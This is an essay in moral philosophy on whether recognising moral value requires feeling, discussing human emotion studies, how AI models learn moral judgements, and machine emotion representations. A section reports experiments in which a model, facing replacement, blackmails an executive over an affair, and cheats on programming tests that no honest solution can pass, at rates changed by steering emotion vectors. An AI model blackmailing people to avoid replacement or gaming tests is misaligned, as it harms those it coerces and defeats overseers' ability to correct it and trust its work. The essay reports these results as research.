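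Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed fifty such experiments, published and unpublished, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made people's judgements more severe by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This small effect disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect than other methods of inducing disgust. In a later replication, however, Johnson and colleagues (2016) repeated one of Schnall's experiments with far more participants and found no effect. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) reported a joint attempt by several laboratories to repeat an experiment in which a bitter drink had made people's judgements harsher. With more than 1,100 participants, they found no good evidence that it did.

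This counts against the view that people base their moral verdicts on whatever they happen to be feeling, but it counts much less against the perceptual theory of emotion. If a person's disgust at a smell presents anything as bad, it presents the smell as bad, so Tappolet and Döring have no reason to expect it to make tax evasion seem worse. To test their theory, an experimenter would have to change what a person feels about tax evasion itself without changing what she believes about it, which is much harder than using a bitter drink to induce unrelated disgust.

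In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients accepted harming one person for the greater good less often than other people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal during the task. Patients with prefrontal injuries, by contrast, felt less and accepted such harms more often. Together, these findings make it plausible that feelings about an act influence people's verdicts. But someone who cannot imagine a scene properly may also overlook the people whom the harm would save, so the hippocampal patients' arousal may not explain their answers.

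Weak feeling also seems to affect judgements about accidents. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did, and suggested that the psychopathic offenders did not appreciate the victims' emotional experience. Their judgements were not clearly mistaken. If a cook kills a guest with mushrooms she had every reason to think were safe, it is reasonable to say that she did nothing wrong, and people who blame her may be letting their horror at the death affect their view of what she did. As with the prefrontal patients' judgements about hard dilemmas, less feeling produced a different verdict, and one would need to settle the moral question before calling that verdict worse.

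The case that people with reduced emotion are making a mistake is stronger when the harm is emotional. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that people can answer the standard dilemmas by reasoning about abstract principles, and that this is why so many studies find nothing unusual in the moral judgements of people with psychopathy. The researchers asked people in the community about causing others distress or physical harm, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about distress. The paper attributes this to a failure to learn from one's own emotional responses that frightening people is something to avoid. But a man who has seldom been frightened may underestimate how bad it is to be threatened. If so, he is mistaken about one of the non-moral facts on which the wrongness of a threat depends, and he might correct the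 mistake by asking people who have been threatened what it was like.

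## How learned systems pick up moral value, and where human feeling enters

Even people with psychopathy or prefrontal injuries have some feelings, but few people think a computer model feels horror at a burning cat. (Whether it has emotion-like states is a separate question.) Developers can still train a model to classify burning the cat as wrong, using labelled cases or comparisons between outputs.

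### Learning from labelled cases

In supervised learning, people label many cases and a model learns to predict the labels. Suppose the case is "a boy sets fire to a cat for fun" and the possible labels are "wrong" and "acceptable". Training then goes like this:

1. The model converts the words into numbers and calculates a probability for each label, say 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable".
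2. The training software compares these probabilities with the label a person gave. If the label is "wrong", a standard measure of the model's error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.
3. The software adjusts the model's internal settings to make the error smaller. If the probability of "wrong" rose to 0.9, the error would fall to about 0.11.
4. The software repeats this for all the training cases, usually several times. The developers then test the model on cases they have held back.

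The model's probabilities predict what people will say. If seven out of ten raters call an act wrong, the model does best by giving "wrong" a probability of 0.7. This does not mean the act has a 70% chance of being wrong.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe Delphi, a model they trained in this way. They took a language model already trained on a large body of text and on common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Given a short description of an act, Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and adds a phrase such as "it's rude".

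### Learning from comparisons

In preference learning, people compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. They might see two replies to someone who wants to get out of a promise. Developers then fit a score r to each output so that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If reply a scores 1.2 and reply b scores 0.2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that a rater prefers a is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If raters choose a more often than that, the fitting process moves the scores further apart. A model can learn to calculate scores for outputs that nobody has compared, and developers can use these scores as rewards for training another system. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that in this last step, known as reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and learns which ones bring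 higher rewards.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, so no score marks the boundary between right and wrong. If both replies recommend lying, one of them still gets the higher score. Raters may also prefer a reply because it is clearer or more polite.

Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that an artificial system can embody moral values, because values rank options and motivate choices, and the model that guides a system's decisions can do something similar. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks that moral judgement takes more than this. Someone who makes a moral judgement can step back from any preference, even one that everybody shares, and ask whether it would be good to satisfy it. Sparks criticises Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's preferences from their behaviour, pointing out that people have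 at various times collectively preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or gender.

His objection also applies to fitted scores. A score tracks what raters prefer, so it tracks what is good only to the extent that they prefer good things. But if they usually do, the score could be a useful guide to moral value even though the system never assesses whether their preferences are good. Sparks's demand that the system be able to assess this is more relevant to whether it makes moral judgements of its own.

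Neither kind of training requires the model to feel anything. The error in the first procedure shrinks, and the scores in the second move apart, whether or not the model has feelings about the cat or the promise. This does not prove that trained models have no feelings.

### Where human feeling enters

The feelings of the people who provide the labels can affect how they label. One rater who reads about the burning cat may feel revolted and label the act "wrong" for that reason, while another may calmly apply a principle and choose the same label. The model cannot learn from the label alone which of them felt something. Some of Delphi's answers do use emotional language, such as "it is gross" and "it is disgusting". Jiang and colleagues warn that people sometimes express contempt for minorities as moral disgust or outrage, and a model can learn from those reactions too.

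Feeling also enters through the text that a language model learns from before anyone gives it labelled cases. People write about being hurt, ashamed or furious, and often say why. This earlier learning seems to matter a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on only 0.1% of the examples, or fewer than two thousand judgements, its accuracy was already 86.9%, compared with about 93% when they used them all. Because Delphi learned from much more than labelled cases, its success does little to settle the dispute about shapelessness.

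The text can also pass on people's biases. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. This bias might come from human resentment of machines or from a belief that machines ought to be safer than people. A model could pick it up from text in either case.

Finally, someone has to decide which cases people will label and which labels they can use. After the public tried a demonstration of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues found that their data had too little on topics such as "mass genocide for greater good". They selected 78,131 of the public's queries, asked people to correct Delphi's answers where necessary, and trained an improved version. Shock at some of the answers may have helped people see what was missing, though a calm check could have found it too.

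Jiang and colleagues also chose not to separate moral norms from social conventions, because they accept recent arguments that the distinction is incoherent. Their negative category therefore includes bad manners as well as killing. A model could predict this category perfectly without distinguishing the two kinds of norm, as most young children do. Its accuracy would show that it had learned what people disapprove of, rather than what they consider morally wrong.

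### How well models sort moral cases

When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on judgements they had held back from training, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. Language models without this training did worse, with GPT-4 at 79.5%. But the held-back cases came from the same collections as the training cases, so the test mainly covered familiar kinds of situation.

The researchers also wrote 259 new situations in which added details could change the verdict. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A model that reacted only to the word "killing" could not make these distinctions. When an added detail changed people's judgements, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction. It matched both the direction and the size of the change 74.5% of the time.

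Other changes affect Delphi's answers when they should not. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights. Delphi's answers contradicted this in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor people, homeless people and other groups defined by socioeconomic position. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. The two wordings differ slightly in meaning, since poor people may in practice lack a right they ought to have, but this does not excuse answers that deny any group a human right.

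Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, cite a clearer example. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found in 2022 that they could reverse language models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant, so at least one verdict must be mistaken. The models were presumably relying on features of the language that usually accompany wrongness but can occur without it. Wording sways people too, and tracking requires reliability rather than perfection. Still, a high score on one set of descriptions shows only that a model is reliable for descriptions of that kind.

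According to a survey of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, most evaluations ask whether a model's judgements match people's on carefully prepared cases. Whoever prepares such a case has already decided what to mention, and so has done part of the work of recognising what matters. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, one with twelve published cases and one with twelve new ones. They removed morally loaded language from the new cases, which also contained irrelevant details. In each experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people had to do five things:

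- identify the morally relevant features of each case
- say how important each feature was
- give reasons why the features mattered
- reach an overall judgement
- say what further information they would need.

Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers to each task and chose the better one. Kilov and colleagues analysed these choices with the same formula that preference learning uses. The table shows their results for the first task, converted into the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one. A figure above 50% favours the model.

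| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks when given the published cases. On the new cases, three models did worse at identifying what was relevant, and two of these also did worse at judging how important it was. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate models' moral competence because they don't require models to identify what is relevant. They add that the published cases may also have been in the models' training data.

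The experiments measure which answers people prefer, and those preferences may depend partly on style. The human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than other people, so either philosophers are not especially good at these tasks or the assessors could not tell that their answers were better. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases, which might have made them easier for it. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

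Even so, the results bear on Hutton's argument that emotion helps people to notice what matters. Three of the six models showed no significant disadvantage in noticing relevant features, and there is no reason to suppose that these three have more feelings than the others. A lack of feeling may make the task harder, but it cannot by itself explain why some models failed where others did not.

### Predicting what people will feel

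If moral value depends on human feeling, a model might recognise it better by learning to predict how people feel. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested how well 180 vision models could do this. Many of the models had been trained to recognise objects, and none had been trained specifically to predict feelings.

Their main test used 900 photographs that people had rated for how pleasant, emotionally arousing and beautiful they were. For each photograph, Conwell and colleagues recorded the numbers a model produced, then used a simple linear formula to predict people's average rating from those numbers. When predicting a photograph's rating, they always fitted the formula without that photograph. The formula therefore learned from ratings of feeling, which the vision models had not been trained on.

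Because raters disagree, no model could predict their ratings perfectly. Conwell and colleagues therefore calculated what share of the explainable variation each model accounted for. They squared the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, then divided the result by the square of the ratings' reliability. For pleasantness, models trained to recognise objects had an average correlation of 0.663, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.992, which gives 0.44/0.98, or about 45%.

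Averaged over all the ratings, including beauty ratings of a second set of images, these models accounted for 53.5% of the explainable variation. The best vision-only model accounted for 72.9%, and the best model trained on both images and captions for 87.0%. By comparison, *SpiderNets* (2025) cites earlier work in which properties such as colour and texture explained about 20% of the variation in pleasantness ratings. Every untrained model that Conwell and colleagues tested did worse than its trained counterpart.

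The 87.0% needs careful interpretation. Captions often contain phrases like "a beautiful sunset", so the model behind that figure may have learned directly from what people wrote about their feelings. Predictions for individuals were also much weaker than those for group averages, with a mean correlation of about 0.40 for pleasantness. In the main set, the models did worst with photographs of people (0.61, compared with 0.76 for scenery), which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to use them in ethics.

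A model can predict affect without recognising moral value. A photograph of an operation may be unpleasant although the surgeon is doing nothing wrong, and a photograph of a fraudster smiling at a client may be pleasant. Emotions like fear and anger are closer to value than pleasantness is, but people are often afraid of harmless spiders, and a model that correctly predicts their fear has not detected a danger. In D'Arms and Jacobson's terms, it predicts what people feel, not whether the feeling fits.

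Predicting feelings may also require information about the viewer. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tests whether models better predict viewers' ratings on 18 emotional scales when given each viewer's age, sex, country and initial mood. A viewer's mood may well change how she feels about a photograph of a beating, but it does not change whether the beating was wrong.

Conwell and colleagues' results still matter for sentimentalism because they suggest that a system can get a good deal of information about human feelings without sharing them. If cruelty is what merits a certain kind of anger, an unfeeling system could use its predictions of anger as evidence of cruelty. It would also need a way to determine when to discount people's anger.

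### Is the recognition borrowed?

Someone who thinks that recognising value requires affect can accept all these results and argue that the models are borrowing:

1. A model's moral verdicts are accurate because it has learned from human judgements and human writing.
2. Human beings could make those judgements only because they, or the people they learned from, had feelings.
3. So the model's accuracy depends on human feeling.
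4. So its accuracy does not show that anyone could recognise moral value in a world without feeling.

Sparks makes a related complaint that does not rest on feeling. He thinks a machine trained to predict people's moral judgements would be "aping" imperfect humans at a particular time and place, and that relying on such machines could stop moral thought from developing.

The second step assumes that moral knowledge originally comes from feeling, which Audi, Huemer and other intuitionists deny. If the intuitionists are right, the model learned from people's understanding, and people's feelings were incidental. A model's success cannot settle this, because its training data would look much the same on either view.

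But if the second step is true, the conclusion is plausible, though limited, because it concerns only where the ability came from, not what exercising it requires. Delphi could sort a new case correctly with nobody present, even after everyone who labelled its training data had died. If tracking moral value only requires sorting cases reliably, regardless of what else the system understands, then a system can track moral value even if it got that ability from people.

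The usual reply to the borrowing argument is that people also learn most of their morality from others. Few adults who condemn perjury, for example, have witnessed it. If we accept that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, we cannot dismiss an ability or a belief just because it came from someone else. A separate objection is that a model knows nothing because it has no beliefs or cannot justify them.

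The reply does not quite remove the worry, because people also correct what they have learned. Someone whose parents taught her that it was fine to hit servants may come to see that it is not. A model that can only reproduce its raters' judgements will reproduce their mistakes. Delphi, for example, labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although Jiang and colleagues note that people there consider it offensive.

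Jiang and colleagues tested one way to correct such a model. Their approach came from the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about cases and later added that general principles should be used to correct those judgements. Their hybrid version of Delphi breaks a description into parts, rephrases it, and collects Delphi's classifications of the results. It adds judgements based on ten general rules, such as "do not kill", then looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest conflicts. The hybrid classifies "Mass genocide for greater good" as wrong, even though Delphi alone classifies "achieve a greater good" as positive. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult, morally charged cases and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

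This correction involves no new feeling in anyone. But the rules came from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, and people decided how to apply them, so a defender of the borrowing argument will say that the system has borrowed again.

Moral models lack the kind of independent support that thermometers have. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how warm things felt. They now trust thermometers over their own skin because different instruments agree with one another and fit a well-tested theory of heat. When a moral model disagrees with its raters, the only way to find out which is right is more moral thinking, and for now people have to do most of it.

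### Railton on ethical learning

Children do not simply absorb what adults tell them, so anyone who replies that people also borrow their morality may be conceding too much. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, reports that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question an adult's rule if they think it unduly harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. They also try to stop others from doing wrong. He concludes that young children are to a considerable extent independent ethical learners.

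Railton asks how an artificial system could become sensitive to ethical concerns. He defines this sensitivity as a robust and reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. Detection alone is not enough, since a system could detect that a patient is in pain and do nothing about it. But the definition does not mention feeling.

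He thinks that children develop this sensitivity partly through learning to predict other people. By about nine months, infants can work out someone's goal from what she does. By the end of their first year, they have begun to distinguish deliberate acts from accidents. They learn to represent other people's wants and beliefs as different from their own, because otherwise they would keep getting their predictions wrong. The same information is useful in ethics, because a child who knows that her brother broke the cup by accident has a reason not to blame him.

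Railton compares this to learning a language. Children become fluent with little explicit instruction, and language models pick up grammatical structure from large amounts of text without anyone programming it in. Perhaps an artificial system could likewise learn what is ethically relevant from how people interact. In his example, a system could recognise, without feeling any nostalgia, that "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" is a better translation of a line of French poetry than "Where are the snows of previous years?"

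Railton says something similar about empathy. People often understand others by simulating their feelings, but a system might model what someone wants and how she will react without "reliving the experience". He adds that the system would also have to give her goals weight for their own sake when deciding what to do. Modelling her mind is not enough, since a confidence trickster also needs an excellent model of his victim's mind. A defender of affect is most likely to object here that giving weight to someone's goals for her own sake *is* caring about her, and that caring involves feeling. Railton would presumably answer that the weight could just be part of how the system chooses between actions.

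Railton points to governments, companies and universities as evidence that agents can follow norms without emotions of their own, since these institutions make commitments and hold themselves to rules. But the people who run them have feelings. A company may recall a dangerous toy because someone in a meeting was horrified by the accident reports. A better example would be an institution whose members all lacked feeling, but none exists.

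The evidence about children has a similar limitation. Railton says that infants need curiosity and must find it "discomfiting in themselves" when their expectations fail, which sounds like affect. The children who object to unfair rules may be angry or upset. His account makes it plausible that much ethical learning consists of modelling other people's minds, but the only learners known to have developed this way had feelings throughout.

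Railton also doubts that the brain divides neatly into reason and emotion. As he describes it, affect combines many kinds of information and evaluation, then adjusts attention, memory, inference and readiness to act so that they all deal with the same problem. If a toddler runs into the road, a driver's fear makes her look at the child and brake, and she stops thinking about the conversation she was having. Railton suggests that designers of artificial systems may want to copy how affect works, but he does not claim that they would have to copy how it feels.

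## Does a learned system need something like emotion of its own?

The fear that makes Railton's driver brake directs her attention, gives the toddler's safety more weight than her conversation, and moves her to act. If Kauppinen is right, feeling also keeps people from making excuses. A learned system may need something that serves these functions, but it needs affect only if nothing without feeling could serve them.

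"Something like emotion" could mean three things in a learned system. A reward signal is a number that training software uses to adjust the system. The system can usually run without it after training. A representation of emotion is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about an emotion, whether the user's, a fictional character's or nobody's in particular. Felt experience is what a person has when her burnt hand hurts. A system that receives a low reward or represents a user's fear does not necessarily feel anything.

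### Attention and weight

Attention seems the easiest of the four jobs to do without feeling. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that people can recognise a rights violation from a description without feeling anything about it. Someone who knew which brain states go with pain could also use them to identify pain.

Semler separates noticing such a feature from treating it as a reason. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a quick path, where he will injure a bystander, or a slower one, where he will hurt nobody. He might notice the injury without counting it against the quick path. Another person might count pain as a reason but miss much of the pain around him because he reads faces badly. Semler thinks a system treats the injury as a reason if the injury affects how the system evaluates the two paths. A system could meet this condition by applying a penalty for injuries,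 without feeling anything.

Deciding how large the penalty should be is harder. The driver's fear makes her put the toddler's life ahead of her conversation without calculating how far one outweighs the other. A system without fear could learn the weights from people's judgements, but Aliman and Kester (2019) argue in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* that it may go wrong if its model of those judgements leaves out affect.

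Aliman and Kester discuss utility functions, which assign numbers to things according to how desirable they are. Suppose a pensioner loses £100, either because she dropped it in the street or because a pickpocket took it. A function U(s′) that depends only on the resulting state s′ has to give both cases the same number. Aliman and Kester instead propose Uₓ(s, a, s′), which depends on the state beforehand, the act and the result, as a particular perceiver x sees them. They also make the number depend on x's state of mind, and therefore on signals from inside x's body and on what x perceives and remembers. Two people who know the same facts about the theft may then give it different numbers because one feels sick about it. A function that left out such differences might miss distinctions that people draw, and an attacker could search for cases where it goes wrong.

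This claim is about what a model of human judgement has to include. The function could record that x felt sick without anything in the system feeling sick, so the proposal requires representations of affect, not affect itself. The proposal also aims to match people's verdicts, which their moods can change without changing whether the act was wrong.

Aliman and Kester rely partly on the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that the human brain makes no decision without affect, even when the decision seems unemotional. If she is right, the magistrate did feel something at her fortieth cruelty case, as people do whenever they judge. But affect would then also accompany long division, so its presence in moral judgement gives us no special reason to think that we recognise wrongs by means of it.

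### Acting on another's need

A system that notices a need and gives it weight in a verdict will not help anyone unless it also acts. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can act for moral reasons without sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms are a reason for a kind neighbour to help, but Véliz thinks they only trigger an instruction in the robot, because nothing matters to it. When people consider an action, they imagine the pain or pleasure it might cause, and flinch or smile at the thought. Following Hume, Véliz holds that belief without feeling would not move anyone to act morally.

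Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a much simpler version of the idea that an agent has to share another's distress in order to help. They simulated agents that have to maintain their own energy. In the first experiment, each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. Only one agent can reach the food, and at each step it can either eat or pass food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

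Each agent has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the state it is meant to maintain. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when energy is low. An agent earns reward in proportion to how much its drive falls. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food:

- one with only its own drive and no information about its partner
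- one that can also observe its partner's energy
- one that cannot observe its partner's energy, but whose drive includes half of its partner's drive
- one that can observe its partner's energy and also has the combined drive.

Over twenty training runs, only the two versions with the combined drive learned to keep both agents going. The version that only observed its partner did no better than the one with neither the drive nor information about its partner. The version with the combined drive but no information passed food often and indiscriminately, while the version with both passed it mainly when its partner was low.

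Most of this result follows from how the reward is calculated. When a hungry partner gets food, its drive falls by about 2.94. The combined drive falls by half that, 1.47, so the agent receives a reward. An agent that only observes its partner receives no reward for feeding it and risks going hungry. Yoshida and Man could have predicted from their equations that observation alone would not produce sharing.

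A later experiment made the partner's need harder to detect. The agent had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions, and it could no longer read its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The agent with the food could learn to infer its own energy from its own expressions, and then use the same method to infer its partner's. The table gives the average length of the test runs.

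| Version of the agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observes the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Combined drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Combined drive, observes the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Combined drive, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The averages for the agents with a combined drive are uncertain by several hundred steps either way, so the differences among the trained versions may be due to chance. These agents kept their partners alive much longer than the others did, even when the decoder was untrained and its readings were close to arbitrary. Yoshida and Man say they cannot yet fully explain this. The result suggests that some of the sharing was not a response to the partner's actual need.

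They call the combined drive "affective empathy", but it consists of adding half of one number to another, and it affects the agent only through the reward. In the first experiment, a trained agent that could not observe its partner kept passing food even though nothing in its state registered the partner's distress at the time. So the experiment supports Véliz's view that information about another's need is not enough to produce help, but not her view that feeling is also needed. Railton's suggestion that a system could give another's goals weight for their own sake describes the combined drive quite well. Véliz can reply that the agents do not act for *moral* reasons, which is hard to dispute, since none of them has any idea of right and wrong.

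The experiment also tests how an agent acts rather than whether it recognises moral value. The agent that observed its partner's decoded energy had the information it needed and still ate the food. In this respect it resembles the salesman who knows what he is doing to his pensioners, although the salesman also knows that it is wrong.

### Emotion representations in a language model

Language models have much richer information about emotion than Yoshida and Man's agents. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each word, a list of numbers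 that describes the activity typical of that emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional language. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user expressed no fear. A representation can therefore register danger, which is part of how fear guides a person's attention.

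To test whether the vectors also affect what the model does, the researchers "steered" it by adding the vectors to its internal activity or subtracting them while it worked. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model, used because the finished version too often suspected a test, blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Slight steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

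Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated on about 5% of attempts when they steered it strongly away from "desperate", and on about 70% when they steered it strongly towards it.

Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. Asked to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, the model strongly preferred being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and steering with the "hostile" vector made it do so less often. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect closely matched how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences before any steering.

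These results show that a representation can partly fill affect's role in moving a system to act, but not that only such a representation could fill it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that other representations are involved in blackmail and cheating, and that they could have extracted vectors for many concepts besides emotions. Valence alone does not explain the results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common.

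When the researchers steered the model away from "nervous" in the blackmail scenario, it blackmailed more often and showed fewer moral reservations. In one transcript, it coolly listed reasons why blackmail was ethically justified, including that exposing infidelity protects marriages. Kauppinen's commander, who feels nothing about cutting off a city's water, might produce a similar list. Perhaps something like nervousness normally keeps the model from accepting such excuses.

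But steering towards "calm" stopped the blackmail altogether, and desperation made the model's reasoning more frantic and its excuses worse. Emotions can affect people in similar ways. Leontes rationalises because he is jealous, and a calmer man might have believed the oracle. Whether an emotion-like state prevents or produces excuses therefore depends on the state. Something quite unlike emotion might also guard against excuses. For example, a developer could have a second system review any plan that harms someone and benefits the system proposing it.

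### Whether moral verdicts change as well

Conduct can change without moral judgement changing. In another transcript, with "calm" suppressed, the model called what it was about to do blackmail and did it anyway. It still classified the act correctly, or at least used the right word. In the transcript with "nervous" suppressed, the model's stated verdict seems to have changed along with its behaviour. A few transcripts are not enough to establish which of these is typical. The rates of blackmail, cheating and stated preference measure what the model does or chooses, and do not show whether steering makes it worse at telling right from wrong.

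Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, measured models' moral verdicts directly, but changed the wording of the cases rather than anything inside the models. They took 4,678 contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used a language model to add an emotion to each. For example, "I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", or the same sentence with sadness. Seven models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7.

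Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B (+1.21 and −1.15 points), and much weaker in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. People who rated the same kind of material showed no such systematic shift.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because what someone feels while acting can reveal why she is doing it. Saim and Jiang found that remorse made acts seem more acceptable and relief made them seem less so. Many people would think better of someone who regretted what she was doing, but Saim and Jiang treat the result as a paradox because remorse is a negative emotion.

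Their second set of cases makes mistakes easier to identify. It contains 1,008 claims in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she has cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group, so it gave the models no good reason to rank the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. Yet the models did so in up to 20% of cases. When this happens, an emotional word has made a model's judgements about what people deserve less accurate.

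Even so, the experiment does not show that emotion influenced the models the way it influences an angry judge. The word "joy" described the narrator's state, and the models may simply have learned that people tend to write approvingly about things done joyfully.

Steering without emotion vectors can also change moral verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering fourteen models with vectors for five moral concepts changed their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. In four of the models, the researchers also steered with narrower internal features linked to the same concepts, and in 17 of 20 comparisons these had at least as large an effect as the vectors. So a representation of a moral concept can influence moral answers directly, though these results don't show whether the answers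 became more accurate.

A more direct test would combine these methods by steering a model towards or away from guilt, anger and fear, then asking it to classify unfamiliar acts whose moral status people already agree on. If suppressing these vectors made the model worse at moral cases but not at equally difficult cases of other kinds, that would be good evidence that it relies on emotion-like states to track moral value. If it still classified the acts correctly but behaved worse, its emotion representations would seem to matter more for conduct than for recognising moral value, though neither result would show that the model felt anything.

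### Moral zombies

Véliz's objection to unfeeling systems does not depend on such experiments. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity, apologise and protect the weak without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks it could do a great deal of good or harm but could not be a moral agent. In her view, today's algorithms are partial zombies because they resemble people in only some tasks.

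Most of her argument is about agency and responsibility. She points out that locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, and that blaming algorithms would let their designers escape blame. These are good reasons to hold people responsible for what their systems do, but they have no bearing on whether a system can tell cruelty from kindness.

Véliz does make one claim about recognition. James Moor distinguished systems that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from agents that can do this and are also conscious. Véliz denies that a system could have these abilities without being conscious. But her own thought experiment suggests otherwise. If a moral zombie behaves exactly as a person does, it must sort cruel acts from kind ones as well as that person, since mistakes such as taking surgery for assault would show in its behaviour.

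Véliz could answer that zombies are imaginary and that real systems will fall short of them. She thinks that nobody can reduce morality to rules. A programmer who told a system not to make people cry would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then further exceptions without end. Finding a rule for "cruel" is difficult in a similar way. This is a serious problem for a system that follows a list of rules, but a system that learns from examples does not need such a list. Semler replies to a similar argument that if morality can't be written down as rules, the problem is how people program machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness.

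Her claim about understanding is harder to answer. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is enough, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler replies that a creature without feeling could still have much of the concept of pain. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It could also have the abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills takes to characterise moral understanding, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in its own words, and applying it to a similar case. Semler adds that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though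 they cannot imagine what its suffering is like, and that someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally.

The people in these examples have all felt something, so the examples do not count against Véliz's modest requirement. Semler admits this and calls the possibility of understanding without any experience partly speculative. But he holds that Véliz must explain why knowing that pain is bad falls short of understanding why causing it is wrong.

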